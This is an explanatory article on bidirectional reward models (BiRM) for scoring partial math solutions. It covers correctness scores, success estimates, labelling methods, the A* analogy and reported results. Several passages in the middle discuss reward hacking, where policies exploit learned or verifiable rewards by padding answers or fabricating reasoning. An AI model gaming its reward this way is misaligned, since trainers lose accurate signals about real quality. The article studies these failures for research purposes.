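# Bidirectional reward models: scoring past reasoning steps together with the chance of reaching the goal

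## What do reward models for step-by-step reasoning measure?

A bidirectional reward model gives an unfinished piece of reasoning two scores and combines them into a single number. One score estimates whether the steps already written are right, and the other estimates how likely the reasoning is to end in the right answer. Most of the work concerns mathematics problems, and the best-known design, BiRM, dates from March 2025. BiRM draws on two older kinds of reward model, each of which gives only one of the two scores. Researchers often use the same name for both older kinds.

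A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to another model's output. Here, that other model is a language model, called the policy or sometimes the generator, that writes a solution one step at a time. The policy writes each step based on the question and the steps so far, which are called the prefix.

### One problem, scored three ways

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their work with a short algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than three times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A solution fits in four steps:

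1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
2. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), or 5x = 6x − 14.
4. So x = 14.

Now suppose that at step 3 the policy mistakenly doubles only the first term in the bracket and writes 5x = 6x − 7. Step 4 then gives x = 7, which is wrong.

An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a finished solution and returns a single score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes the basic method, which is to sample many solutions, mark each right or wrong by its final answer alone, and train a model to predict the mark. A good ORM would give the first solution a score of about 0.97 and the second about 0.02, but the scores would not show where the second went wrong.

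A process reward model (PRM), in the strict sense, returns a correctness score after every step, which estimates whether the steps so far are right. A value model instead returns a success estimate after every step, which is the estimated probability that the policy will reach the right answer if it continues from those steps. The invented scores below show how the two would typically move.

| After step | Correct solution: correctness score | Correct solution: success estimate | Solution with the slip: correctness score | Solution with the slip: success estimate |
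|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Both scores drop at the slip. The correctness score drops because 5x = 6x − 7 is false, and the success estimate drops because most continuations from there end in 7. This estimate is 0.12 rather than zero because the policy sometimes rereads its work and corrects the line. A success estimate always depends on the policy. A stronger policy would correct the line more often, so its success estimate for the same prefix would be higher, but the correctness score would, at least in principle, stay the same because the line is just as wrong.

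The scores can also differ on a finished solution. Suppose the policy makes the slip at step 3 and then a second slip at step 4 that happens to produce 14. Because the final answer is right, the whole solution would be labeled correct in an ORM's training data, and a value model would also give it a high score. A PRM should still give it a low score. Such solutions, which Lightman and colleagues call false positives, are the standard argument for evaluating individual steps.

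### Where the step labels come from

Training a model to score reasoning steps requires labelled steps. Researchers have taken these labels from human judgement, judgement by another language model, and sampled continuations.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect". Step 4 in the table therefore has a low correctness score even though x = 7 follows from the line above it, because that line is false. Uesato's team collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues released a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. For nearly all of this data, they ended labelling at the first bad step, since one mistake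 is enough to show that a solution is wrong.

Even human labels partly reflect whether a step helps reach a solution. Uesato and colleagues' annotators also marked a step as a major mistake if no correct solution could follow without undoing it. In PRM800K, a step is labeled "positive" only if it is correct and makes progress, while a correct step that makes no progress is labeled "neutral". But when Lightman and colleagues turned these labels into scores, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which discards most of the information about progress.

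A language model can label steps more cheaply than human annotators. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a 72-billion-parameter model check every step in a set of 860,000 solutions. The labels are only as good as the model's judgment, but like human labels, they indicate whether each step is right.

The third method asks something else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take a prefix, have a language model finish the solution several times, and compare each final answer with the known one. Each sampled continuation is a rollout. With N rollouts ending in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and a correct answer $a^*$, the soft label is the share that came out right,

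$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

and the hard label is 1 if any rollout came out right and 0 otherwise. The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of the chance of success, that is, an estimate from random samples. No one ever inspects the step. Suppose one of eight rollouts from the faulty step 3 catches the mistake and reaches 14. The soft label is then 0.125 and the hard label is 1, so the hard label marks a false equation as a good step. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on the hard version, with eight rollouts per step, because it fitted an ordinary language-model training pipeline. As evidence about correctness, rollout labels are noisy.

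Zhang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of the three, training models on each kind of label and giving them two tests. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It is scored by F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. In the other test, the model picks the best of eight solutions and is scored by how often its pick has the right final answer.

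| Source of labels | Labelled samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Right answers when choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The three models rank in opposite order on the two measures: human labels gave the best error-finder, from the least data, and rollout labels gave the best answer-picker. The right-hand column is weak evidence, because its scores span only one percentage point and taking the most common of the eight answers beat all three models (66.2%). The gaps in F1 are much larger, and the judge and rollout labels cover the same solutions, so the difference between those two rows comes from the labels. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and rollouts agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data remained.

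Human and judge labels train a model to measure correctness, and rollout labels train it to measure expected success. Papers call both kinds of model "process reward models" (PRMs). Wang, Li and colleagues use that name while defining the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". Zhang and colleagues object to this usage and reserve "value model" for anything that predicts future success. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* which of the two they mean. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), sorts step labels into "value" and "correctness" and classes BiRM as a hybrid of the two. Another survey, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), wrongly describes Math-Shepherd as validating steps with symbolic tools,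 when it only checks where the rollouts end up. Because usage varies, a reader needs to check a PRM's training labels to know what its score means.

Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict after every step whether the final answer would be correct, so partway through a solution it is in effect a value model. They were surprised to find that its predictions agreed better with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to their dataset of grade-school word problems. On easy problems a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of a correct final answer may be hard to tell apart.

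### What people do with the scores

Every learned reward model makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how strongly the user optimizes for the score. The three common uses, from weakest to strongest optimization, are Best-of-N, beam search and reinforcement learning.

In Best-of-N, the policy writes N complete solutions and the user keeps the one with the highest score. A model that scores steps needs a rule for combining the step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, while Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest. With 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM of Lightman and colleagues picked a right answer on 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems, against 72.4% for their ORM, although the two models had quite different training sets. Best-of-N limits how far the scores can shift the output, because it only chooses among solutions the policy would write anyway. It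 can make any particular solution at most N times more likely.

The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a score far higher than its quality warrants, and Best-of-N picks that one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that turn images and instructions into actions, selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores as N grew.

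Beam search applies the score while the policy is still writing the solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual procedure. At each step the policy proposes K partial solutions, the reward model scores them, the best b survive, and each survivor produces K/b continuations for the next round. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats Best-of-N as the special case with a single round. In the four-step algebra problem, with eight candidates per step and one survivor, the policy writes about as much text as in Best-of-8. But selection can now make a given solution up to 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 times likelier, compared with at most eight times in Best-of-8. If the reward model scores a good prefix too low at step 2, the search also loses that prefix permanently. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing after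 every step raised the final-answer error by one to two percentage points compared with choosing among full solutions.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes solutions, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring text more probable, and the cycle repeats. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, rewarding it after each step. Its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when it was trained with an ORM's score at the end of each solution. The only limit on how much more likely a given kind of solution can become is any penalty the trainers add for drifting from the original policy.

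*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) complicates this ranking. As the policy moved further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ), reinforcement learning both improved and worsened results more slowly than Best-of-N. Training is the harshest use of a reward model because it can move the policy much further.

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving, or while harming, what the score was meant to measure. For example, if human raters tend to prefer fuller answers, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score longer answers higher. A policy trained against it then learns to pad its answers, which raises their scores without making them better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds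 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their account, strong optimization leads the policy to produce kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is a poor measure of quality.

### Learned scores beside verifiable rewards

For much of mathematics and programming, trainers can replace learned scores with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one or runs the code against tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits such rewards with making reinforcement learning central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task verifiable wherever possible, because the check takes almost no compute, returns the same result every time, and has far fewer loopholes to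 exploit than a learned approximation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs reintroduce, in scoring steps, the weakness that verifiable rewards had removed from scoring answers.

That seems broadly right about training, with two qualifications. First, checking the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and Wang, Tian and colleagues count fabricated reasoning under verifiable rewards as reward hacking too. Second, learned step scores sometimes work better than verifiable rewards even where an answer key exists. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model against their PRM and got accuracy 4% higher than with a verifiable reward, although their PRM did not rule out hacking. In their survey of the field, Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than ORMs for choosing among solutions to multi-step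 problems, but that the case for using them in reinforcement learning is much less clear.

Learned scores remain necessary where no answer key exists. The usual example is open-ended helpfulness. Another is scientific work, for which *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a "reliability cliff", where the reward's agreement with the truth falls sharply once a program can no longer check the result. Learned scores are also needed in ordinary use, because a person who asks a new question does not have the answer, as trainers do for their training problems. A system that writes eight solutions and must return one therefore needs another way to choose. Unfinished solutions also have no final answer to check. After step 2 of the algebra problem, a search choosing which prefix to extend must rely on an estimate, either of whether the work so far is right or of whether it will reach the correct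 answer.

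## Why score both past correctness and the chance of success?

Either score can mislead when used alone, because a partial solution with no mistakes can still fail to reach the right answer, and one with a mistake can still reach it.

The Game of 24 illustrates the first failure. The player has to make 24 from four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. From 4, 4, 10 and 10, a policy might begin with 4 + 4 = 8. The sum is right, but no combination of 8, 10 and 10 makes 24. Beginning with 10 × 10 = 100 does lead to a solution, since 100 − 4 = 96 and 96 ÷ 4 = 24. A perfectly accurate correctness score would be the same for both openings. In a milder version of this failure, the step is sound and a solution exists, but this particular policy usually gets the rest wrong.

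A wrong step can still lead to the right answer if the policy corrects it or gets lucky. In the earlier algebra problem, the policy might correct the slip at step 3, or a second slip might happen to produce 14. A nonsensical method can also happen to work. Striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right, so a good estimate of the chance of success would be close to 1.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the earlier steps. As in Uesato and colleagues' labels, every step after a wrong one also counts as wrong. Under this strict standard, a prefix that contains a mistake stays wrong even if the policy later corrects the mistake and the chance of success recovers.

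How often past correctness and the chance of success differ depends heavily on the task. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled steps first for logical correctness alone, then for being both correct and helpful towards the right answer. The two sets of labels agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 56.9% of the time on the Game of 24. When the trained models were used to guide a beam search, the correctness model failed to steer the policy in the Game of 24, while a value model succeeded. On GSM8K, about 66% of the final candidates reached the right answer with either model.

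### What models learn from each kind of label

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues of human, judge and rollout labels points the same way. On average, rollout labels produced the worst error-finder of the three, but the average hides a split by difficulty. These are the F1 scores on the four problem sets that make up ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest:

| Source of labels | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (competition) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
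|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |

The model trained on rollout labels was the best at finding errors in grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. Much of the drop came from false alarms. On OlympiadBench, it marked only 41.3% of the flawless solutions as correct, against 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. This would be expected if the policy often fails to finish hard problems, because a sound step gets a bad label whenever all of its rollouts go wrong later.

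Rollout labels also miss mistakes. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step, about half of them from Omni-MATH. On the Omni-MATH solutions, a model that Zhang's team trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the error 1.2% of the time. The same base model trained on human labels still found it only 28.2% of the time.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared rollout-based labels directly with human labels, without using trained reward models. They labelled steps from PRM800K with rollouts from seven different policies, and these labels matched the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time. Labels from bigger policies did not agree more. They then had a language model find rollouts that succeeded only by correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. For one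 7-billion-parameter policy, this raised agreement with the human labels from 61% to 71%, so such corrections explain some of the mismatch, but most of it remained.

A system can use both signals without outputting two scores. Zhang and colleagues combine them before training, keeping only examples where the judge and the rollouts agree. The rollouts are used just to clean up the labels, and the trained model gives a single correctness score. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on about 1.5 million filtered examples, reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for training on human labels alone, though it had far more training data.

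### Early errors and late errors

BiRM keeps the two signals separate. To motivate this design, Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, report a preliminary test of how well three models detect errors at different points in a solution. The process reward model (PRM) was better at catching errors in early steps, the value model was better in later steps, and BiRM outperformed both throughout.

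A plausible reason for this pattern is that early in a solution, the policy still has many ways to go wrong and many chances to recover, so one mistake may barely change the success estimate. Near the end, few steps remain, so a mistake clearly lowers the chance of a right answer.

The test has some weaknesses as evidence, though. It uses the benchmark from *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, inserted errors into mostly correct solutions. These errors may differ from the mistakes a policy makes by itself. About a quarter of the test cases concern redundant or circular steps, which may neither be false nor prevent a correct answer.

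Song and colleagues also found that PRMs in general, including one trained on rollouts, got better at catching errors the later the errors occurred. This is compatible with BiRM's graph, since a value model could improve faster than a correctness model. But the graph doesn't show that correctness models are good early and bad late.

A model can raise its error-detection accuracy just by marking more steps as wrong. In Song's tests, one PRM correctly labeled 95.5% of the correct steps and 21.2% of the wrong ones, while another correctly labeled 30.1% and 79.7%. The second would look far better on error detection alone. Chen and colleagues plot only error detection, so some of the differences between their three models could come from how readily each one marks a step as wrong.

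BiRM's correctness score is partly forward-looking, because the labeling prompt lets the judge mark a step correct only if it also "contributes to solving the problem".

### The analogy with A* search

Chen and colleagues took the idea of adding the two scores from A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968, as part of a project to build a robot that could plan its own actions. A* builds up many partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

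$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $n$ is the place the route has reached, $g(n)$ is the distance covered so far, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. On a road map, $h$ could be the straight-line distance to the goal. Suppose one route has covered 60 km and stops 50 km short of the goal, while another has covered 30 km and stops 90 km short. Their totals are 110 and 120, so A* extends the first. Nilsson's original plan was to use $h$ alone, and Raphael suggested adding $g$. Without it, the search heads for whatever looks closest to the goal, however long the detour to get there.

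If $h$ never overestimates the remaining distance (a condition called admissibility), the first complete route that A* selects is guaranteed to be the shortest. For example, if A* selects a complete route of 115 km, every other partial route has an $f$ of at least 115. Because $h$ never overestimates, none of them can turn out shorter.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Q\**, carried the formula over to language models. A prefix takes the place of a location, and the search extends the prefix with the highest value of

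$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \lambda h(s_t).$$

Here $g$ summarises the step scores so far, for example by taking the lowest, and $h$ estimates the chance of success if the best available continuation follows. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in all the Q* experiments. With the small open model Llama-2-7B as the policy, Q* solved 78.8% of GSM8K problems using the value model alone and 80.8% with a PRM supplying $g$.

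That is the only result in the paper that isolates the benefit of a correctness score. On the harder MATH problems, the team set $g$ to zero because the PRM's training data overlapped with the test set. In the programming experiment, $g$ was only a penalty for malformed code. The gain of two percentage points on GSM8K is about 26 of the 1,319 test problems, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

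BiRM uses the A* formula, with a weight called β on the success estimate. Chen and colleagues apply the combined score in Best-of-N and beam search, which differ from A* search because they permanently discard low-scoring candidates, while A* can return to a route it set aside earlier.

The formula also loses most of its justification when it is carried over from A* to BiRM. In A*, $g$ and $h$ measure separate parts of the route, so adding them counts nothing twice, but BiRM's two scores are both based on the same prefix. In the earlier algebra example, the slip at step 3 cut the correctness score to 0.04 and the success estimate to 0.12, so adding them penalises the same mistake twice.

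The two scores also can't be added the way distances can. In route search, the distance travelled plus the distance remaining is the length of the whole route. The probability that the steps are right plus the probability that the answer will be right is not the probability of anything. The theory also doesn't determine how to weight the two scores, and Chen and colleagues set the weight β anywhere from 1 to 3.5 depending on the base model and the test set. They don't offer a counterpart to admissibility either. A learned success estimate can be too high or too low, so no guarantee carries over.

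The most serious difference is in the role of $g$. A* needs $g$ because the distance already covered is part of the total it minimises. In the mathematical setting, as Wang, Deng and colleagues define it, the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for everything else, so every unfinished prefix has earned zero. A faithful translation of A* would therefore set $g$ to zero and rank prefixes by the success estimate alone.

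### Is the correctness score redundant?

The same conclusion follows from probability, without any reference to A*. Yu and colleagues argue that a model trained only on final outcomes learns the chance of success at every step. Suppose $n_x$ sampled solutions begin with the prefix $x$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if solution $i$ ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's score $f(x)$ and each $y_i$. The score that does this best is the average,

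$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} y_i,$$

which approaches $P(\text{right answer} \mid x)$ as the samples grow. Now let $c(x)$ be the correctness of the prefix. It depends only on the question and the steps so far, and $x$ already contains both. So

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid x, c(x)) = P(\text{right answer} \mid x).$$

A perfect estimate of the chance of success already accounts for how much each past mistake affects the answer, so adding a correctness score cannot improve the prediction and can make the choice of prefix worse. Suppose prefix A is sound but the policy usually fails from there, with correctness 0.95 and a chance of success of 0.3. Prefix B contains a mistake that the policy usually repairs, with correctness 0.05 and a chance of success of 0.6. Adding the two scores gives 1.25 for A and 0.65 for B, so the combined score selects A even though B is twice as likely to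 lead to a right answer.

This is mathematically sound. Whether it matters in practice depends on how accurate real success estimates are, which policy they describe, and whether people want only a correct answer.

Estimates of the chance of success are noisy. With eight rollouts and a true chance of 0.5, a soft label has a standard error of about 0.18, so labels of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be unusual. With hard labels, a prefix with only a 10% chance of success still has a 57% chance of being labelled good. A value model smooths out some of this noise by learning from many similar prefixes, but *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) is right to treat the chance of success as a hidden quantity that a few samples only partly reveal. A correctness label comes from reading the step, so its errors should be at least partly different, and combining the two estimates can be more accurate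 than either alone.

Yu and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also trained a hybrid model on labels for steps that were both correct and helpful. On GSM8K, where they considered the training data small for the difficulty of the task, 67.4% of the hybrid's final candidates were right, against 65.8% for the value model. In the Game of 24, where data was plentiful, the hybrid learned faster but the value model eventually caught up. This fits the objection fairly well, since information about correctness helps while the success estimate is poor and helps less as the estimate improves. If noise were the only reason to include a correctness score, the score's weight should shrink too.

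A second reason to score past correctness as well is that a success estimate describes one policy, so an estimate trained on one policy's rollouts may be wrong for another. It may even be wrong for the same policy during beam search, which discards some of the bad continuations that the rollouts included. A correctness score should be less affected by these changes.

The estimated chance of success depends on the policy. This is a good reason to add a second signal, but it doesn't show that the signal has to be correctness. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends measuring how much each step changes the chance of success of a second policy, called a prover. The proposed reward adds this change to the original policy's own success estimate, so both terms concern future success.

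The third reply is that the answer is not all that matters. A student who reads the solution to 16/64 learns a false rule, and a policy trained on such solutions may learn it too. For anyone who wants sound reasoning as well as right answers, correctness is a separate goal, and even an accurate estimate of success cannot replace it. Choosing prefix A over prefix B is then a trade-off rather than a mistake. This seems the most durable of the three replies, because better value models would not weaken it. It is also the hardest to test by counting right answers, which is how Chen and colleagues evaluate BiRM's selections.

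Adding past correctness to a weighted chance of success doesn't guarantee that sound reasoning will outscore a lucky solution. When the success estimate is multiplied by β = 2.5, one of the values Chen and colleagues use, a lucky solution with correctness 0.03 and a success estimate of 0.98 scores 2.48, while a sound prefix with correctness 0.97 and a success estimate of 0.55 scores only 2.35.

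## How does BiRM compute and combine the two scores?

BiRM is a language model with two small output layers, one for the correctness score and one for the success estimate, and a formula that adds the two outputs. Chen and colleagues built a version from each of three open language models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The number before the "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

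### Labelling the steps

For each version, Chen and colleagues first trained a policy by fine-tuning the base model on worked solutions to competition problems, in which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had marked the end of each complete step. The policy then generated 15 solutions to each of about 15,000 training questions from GSM8K and MATH, or 225,000 in all.

Tests with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the number of training questions matters more than the number of solutions per question. The tests compared training sets of nearly equal size by having BiRM choose among 512 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. BiRM chose correctly for 61.2% of the problems when trained on 15,000 questions with 8 solutions each, 58.8% with 7,500 questions and 15 solutions each, and 58.2% with 3,750 questions and 30 solutions each. With all 15,000 questions, 15 solutions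 per question worked better than 8 or 30.

Every step needs two labels. For the correctness label, DeepSeek-V3 receives the question, the reference answer and the whole solution, then returns a brief analysis and marks each step "correct", "incorrect" or "unnecessary", meaning valid but unhelpful. The correctness label used in training has only two values, and Chen and colleagues do not say which one an "unnecessary" step gets. If it gets a 0, BiRM learns to penalise unnecessary steps as heavily as incorrect ones.

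DeepSeek-V3 is given the reference answer and the later steps, while BiRM has to predict the verdict from the prefix alone. The reference answer should make mistakes easier to find, but it could also make the verdicts depend on the outcome, if DeepSeek-V3 is more likely to accept doubtful steps when the final answer matches. Chen and colleagues do not report how often DeepSeek-V3's verdicts agree with human ones.

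To label a step's chance of success, the policy generates eight rollouts from that step, and the label is the fraction that reach the right answer. This is the soft label from *Math-Shepherd*. Producing these labels accounts for most of the sampling. If the 225,000 solutions averaged five steps each, labelling them all would take 225,000 × 5 × 8 = 9 million rollouts, while the correctness labels take 225,000 requests to DeepSeek-V3.

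### Two heads on one network

At each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. BiRM starts from the fine-tuned policy's weights and adds two linear layers, each of which computes a weighted sum of the hidden state. One layer, the reward head, outputs the correctness score, and the other, the value head, outputs the success estimate. Both use the hidden state at the last token of each step, so one pass over a solution produces both scores for every step.

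Let $r_t$ and $v_t$ be the correctness and success labels for step $t$, and let $\hat r_t$ and $\hat v_t$ be the outputs of the two heads. For a solution with $m$ steps, the losses are

$$L_{\text{PRM}} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} (\hat r_t - r_t)^2, \qquad L_{\text{VM}} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} (\hat v_t - v_t)^2,$$

and training minimises the average over all solutions of

$$L_{\text{BiRM}} = L_{\text{PRM}} + c \, L_{\text{VM}}.$$

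Chen and colleagues set $c = 1$ and trained for one pass through the data. The faulty step 3 of the algebra problem has a correctness label of 0 and a success label of 0.125, because one rollout in eight succeeded. If the heads output 0.20 for correctness and 0.40 for success, the step adds 0.040 + 0.076 = 0.116 to the loss. Training adjusts both heads and the network they share to reduce the total loss.

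Squared error trains each output towards the average of its labels. The correctness score therefore approximates the probability that DeepSeek-V3 would mark the step correct, and the success estimate approximates the policy's chance of finishing correctly.

Sharing a network means the second score takes little extra computation, and what the network learns from one label may help it predict the other. But sharing may also weaken one reason for using two scores, which is that their errors should partly differ. The labels come from different procedures, but if the shared network misrepresents an equation, both scores will probably be wrong. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with two separate networks trained on the same labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

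### From step scores to one number

BiRM ranks prefixes with the formula it borrows from A*,

$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta \, h(s_t).$$

Here $h$ is the success estimate after the latest step, and $g$ summarises the correctness scores of all the steps so far. Chen and colleagues list the product, the lowest score, the highest score and the average as possible summaries, but do not say which they used in their experiments. The product is the most natural reading, because their definitions equate $g$ with the probability that every step so far is right, which they write as a product.

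The choice matters. These are the four summaries for the two solutions to the algebra problem, using the invented correctness scores from earlier:

| Summary | Correct solution | Solution with the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.92 | 0.001 |
| Lowest | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Highest | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The highest step score doesn't reveal a mistake, and the average can stay high despite a bad step if the earlier steps scored well. The product drops when a step scores badly, but it also penalises longer solutions. Five steps that score 0.97 each have a product of 0.86, while twenty such steps have a product of 0.54, even if all twenty are right.

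The meaning of $h$ also changes when a solution is complete. Yu and colleagues point out that a value model's score for a solution that already contains its answer is just an estimate of whether that answer is right. So in Best-of-N, BiRM's value head acts as an outcome reward model (ORM), and $f$ adds an ORM's score to a PRM's. The success estimate is a forecast only in beam search, where BiRM scores partial solutions.

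### A round of beam search by hand

Suppose the policy writes two possible first steps, A and B, and the search keeps one. Each candidate has only one step, so its $g$ is the same under all four summaries.

| Candidate | Correctness score | Success estimate | $f$ with β = 1 | $f$ with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25 | 0.95 + 0.075 = 1.025 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40 | 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95 |

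B scores 0.30 higher than A on success but 0.15 lower on correctness, so the two tie at β = 0.15/0.30 = 0.5, and B wins for any larger β. With β = 1, the search keeps B and permanently drops A. With β = 0.25, it keeps A.

The search now continues from B with β = 1, and the policy writes two possible second steps. The first has a correctness score of 0.95 and a success estimate of 0.60, and the second has 0.85 and 0.66. If $g$ is the product, the totals are 0.76 + 0.60 = 1.36 and 0.68 + 0.66 = 1.34, so the search keeps the first. If $g$ is the lowest score so far, it is 0.80 for both, and the search keeps the second, by 1.46 to 1.40. If $g$ is the average, the search also keeps the second, by 1.485 to 1.475. Anyone reproducing BiRM's results would therefore need to know which summary Chen and colleagues used.

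The published values of β differ by base model and test set. Gaokao2023 is a set of problems from China's university entrance exam, and BiRM's training questions include none from that source.

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Every value is at least 1, so the success estimate always has at least as much weight as the correctness score, and usually two or three times as much. It is hard to see any other pattern, since MATH-500 has nearly the highest weight with Qwen2.5-7B and the lowest with Llama3.1-8B.

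Chen and colleagues do not explain how they chose the β values or mention a separate set of problems for tuning them. If they picked each β by its accuracy on the test problems, BiRM's published accuracies are somewhat too high, and the comparison with models that have no such weight to tune is somewhat unfair. Someone applying BiRM to a new kind of problem would also have little guidance on choosing β.

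Most of these weights are also high enough for a lucky solution to outscore a sound prefix, as in the earlier example with β = 2.5.

### Three labels for success

Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of label for the value head: the share of correct rollouts (the soft label), whether any rollout is correct (the hard label), and the solution's own final outcome, copied to every step.

The last is the method of OVM, the value model that Yu and colleagues introduced. It labels every step of a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This requires no rollouts beyond the solutions themselves. In effect, it estimates each step's chance of success from a single rollout, the rest of the solution, so a sound first step gets a 0 if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong.

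Training averages these outcomes over all the solutions that share a prefix. For later prefixes, which are mostly unique, the network has to generalise from similar ones. The resulting scores can still be good enough to guide a search. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and 20 candidates per step, OVM solved 78.7% of Game of 24 puzzles, while the same policy solved 11% when it wrote one solution by choosing the most probable token each time.

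The hard label's weakness is that it can hide large differences in the chance of success. If a prefix has a chance of success $p$, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^8$. For candidates A and B above, with chances of 0.30 and 0.60, this is 0.94 and 0.999, so a value head that learned hard labels perfectly would score them almost the same. With β = 1, A would then score 1.89 and B 1.80, and the search would keep A, whereas with soft labels it keeps B. More rollouts make this worse, because the hard label approaches 1 for every prefix with any chance of success.

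In the experiments, the differences are modest. Chen and colleagues trained BiRM with each label and measured how often it chose a right answer from N solutions to each MATH-500 problem:

| Success label | Qwen2.5-7B, N = 128 | Qwen2.5-7B, N = 512 | Llama3.1-8B, N = 128 | Llama3.1-8B, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct rollouts | 62.4% | 63.4% | 45.4% | 45.6% |
| Any correct rollout | 62.1% | 62.8% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
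| Copied final outcome | 61.8% | 61.1% | 44.9% | 44.2% |

The soft label scores highest in every column. It also scores highest on Gaokao2023, except for a tie with the copied outcome for Llama3.1-8B at N = 512. This consistency is the best evidence for the soft label, because the individual gaps are small. With Qwen2.5-7B at N = 512, for example, the soft label leads the hard label by 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500.

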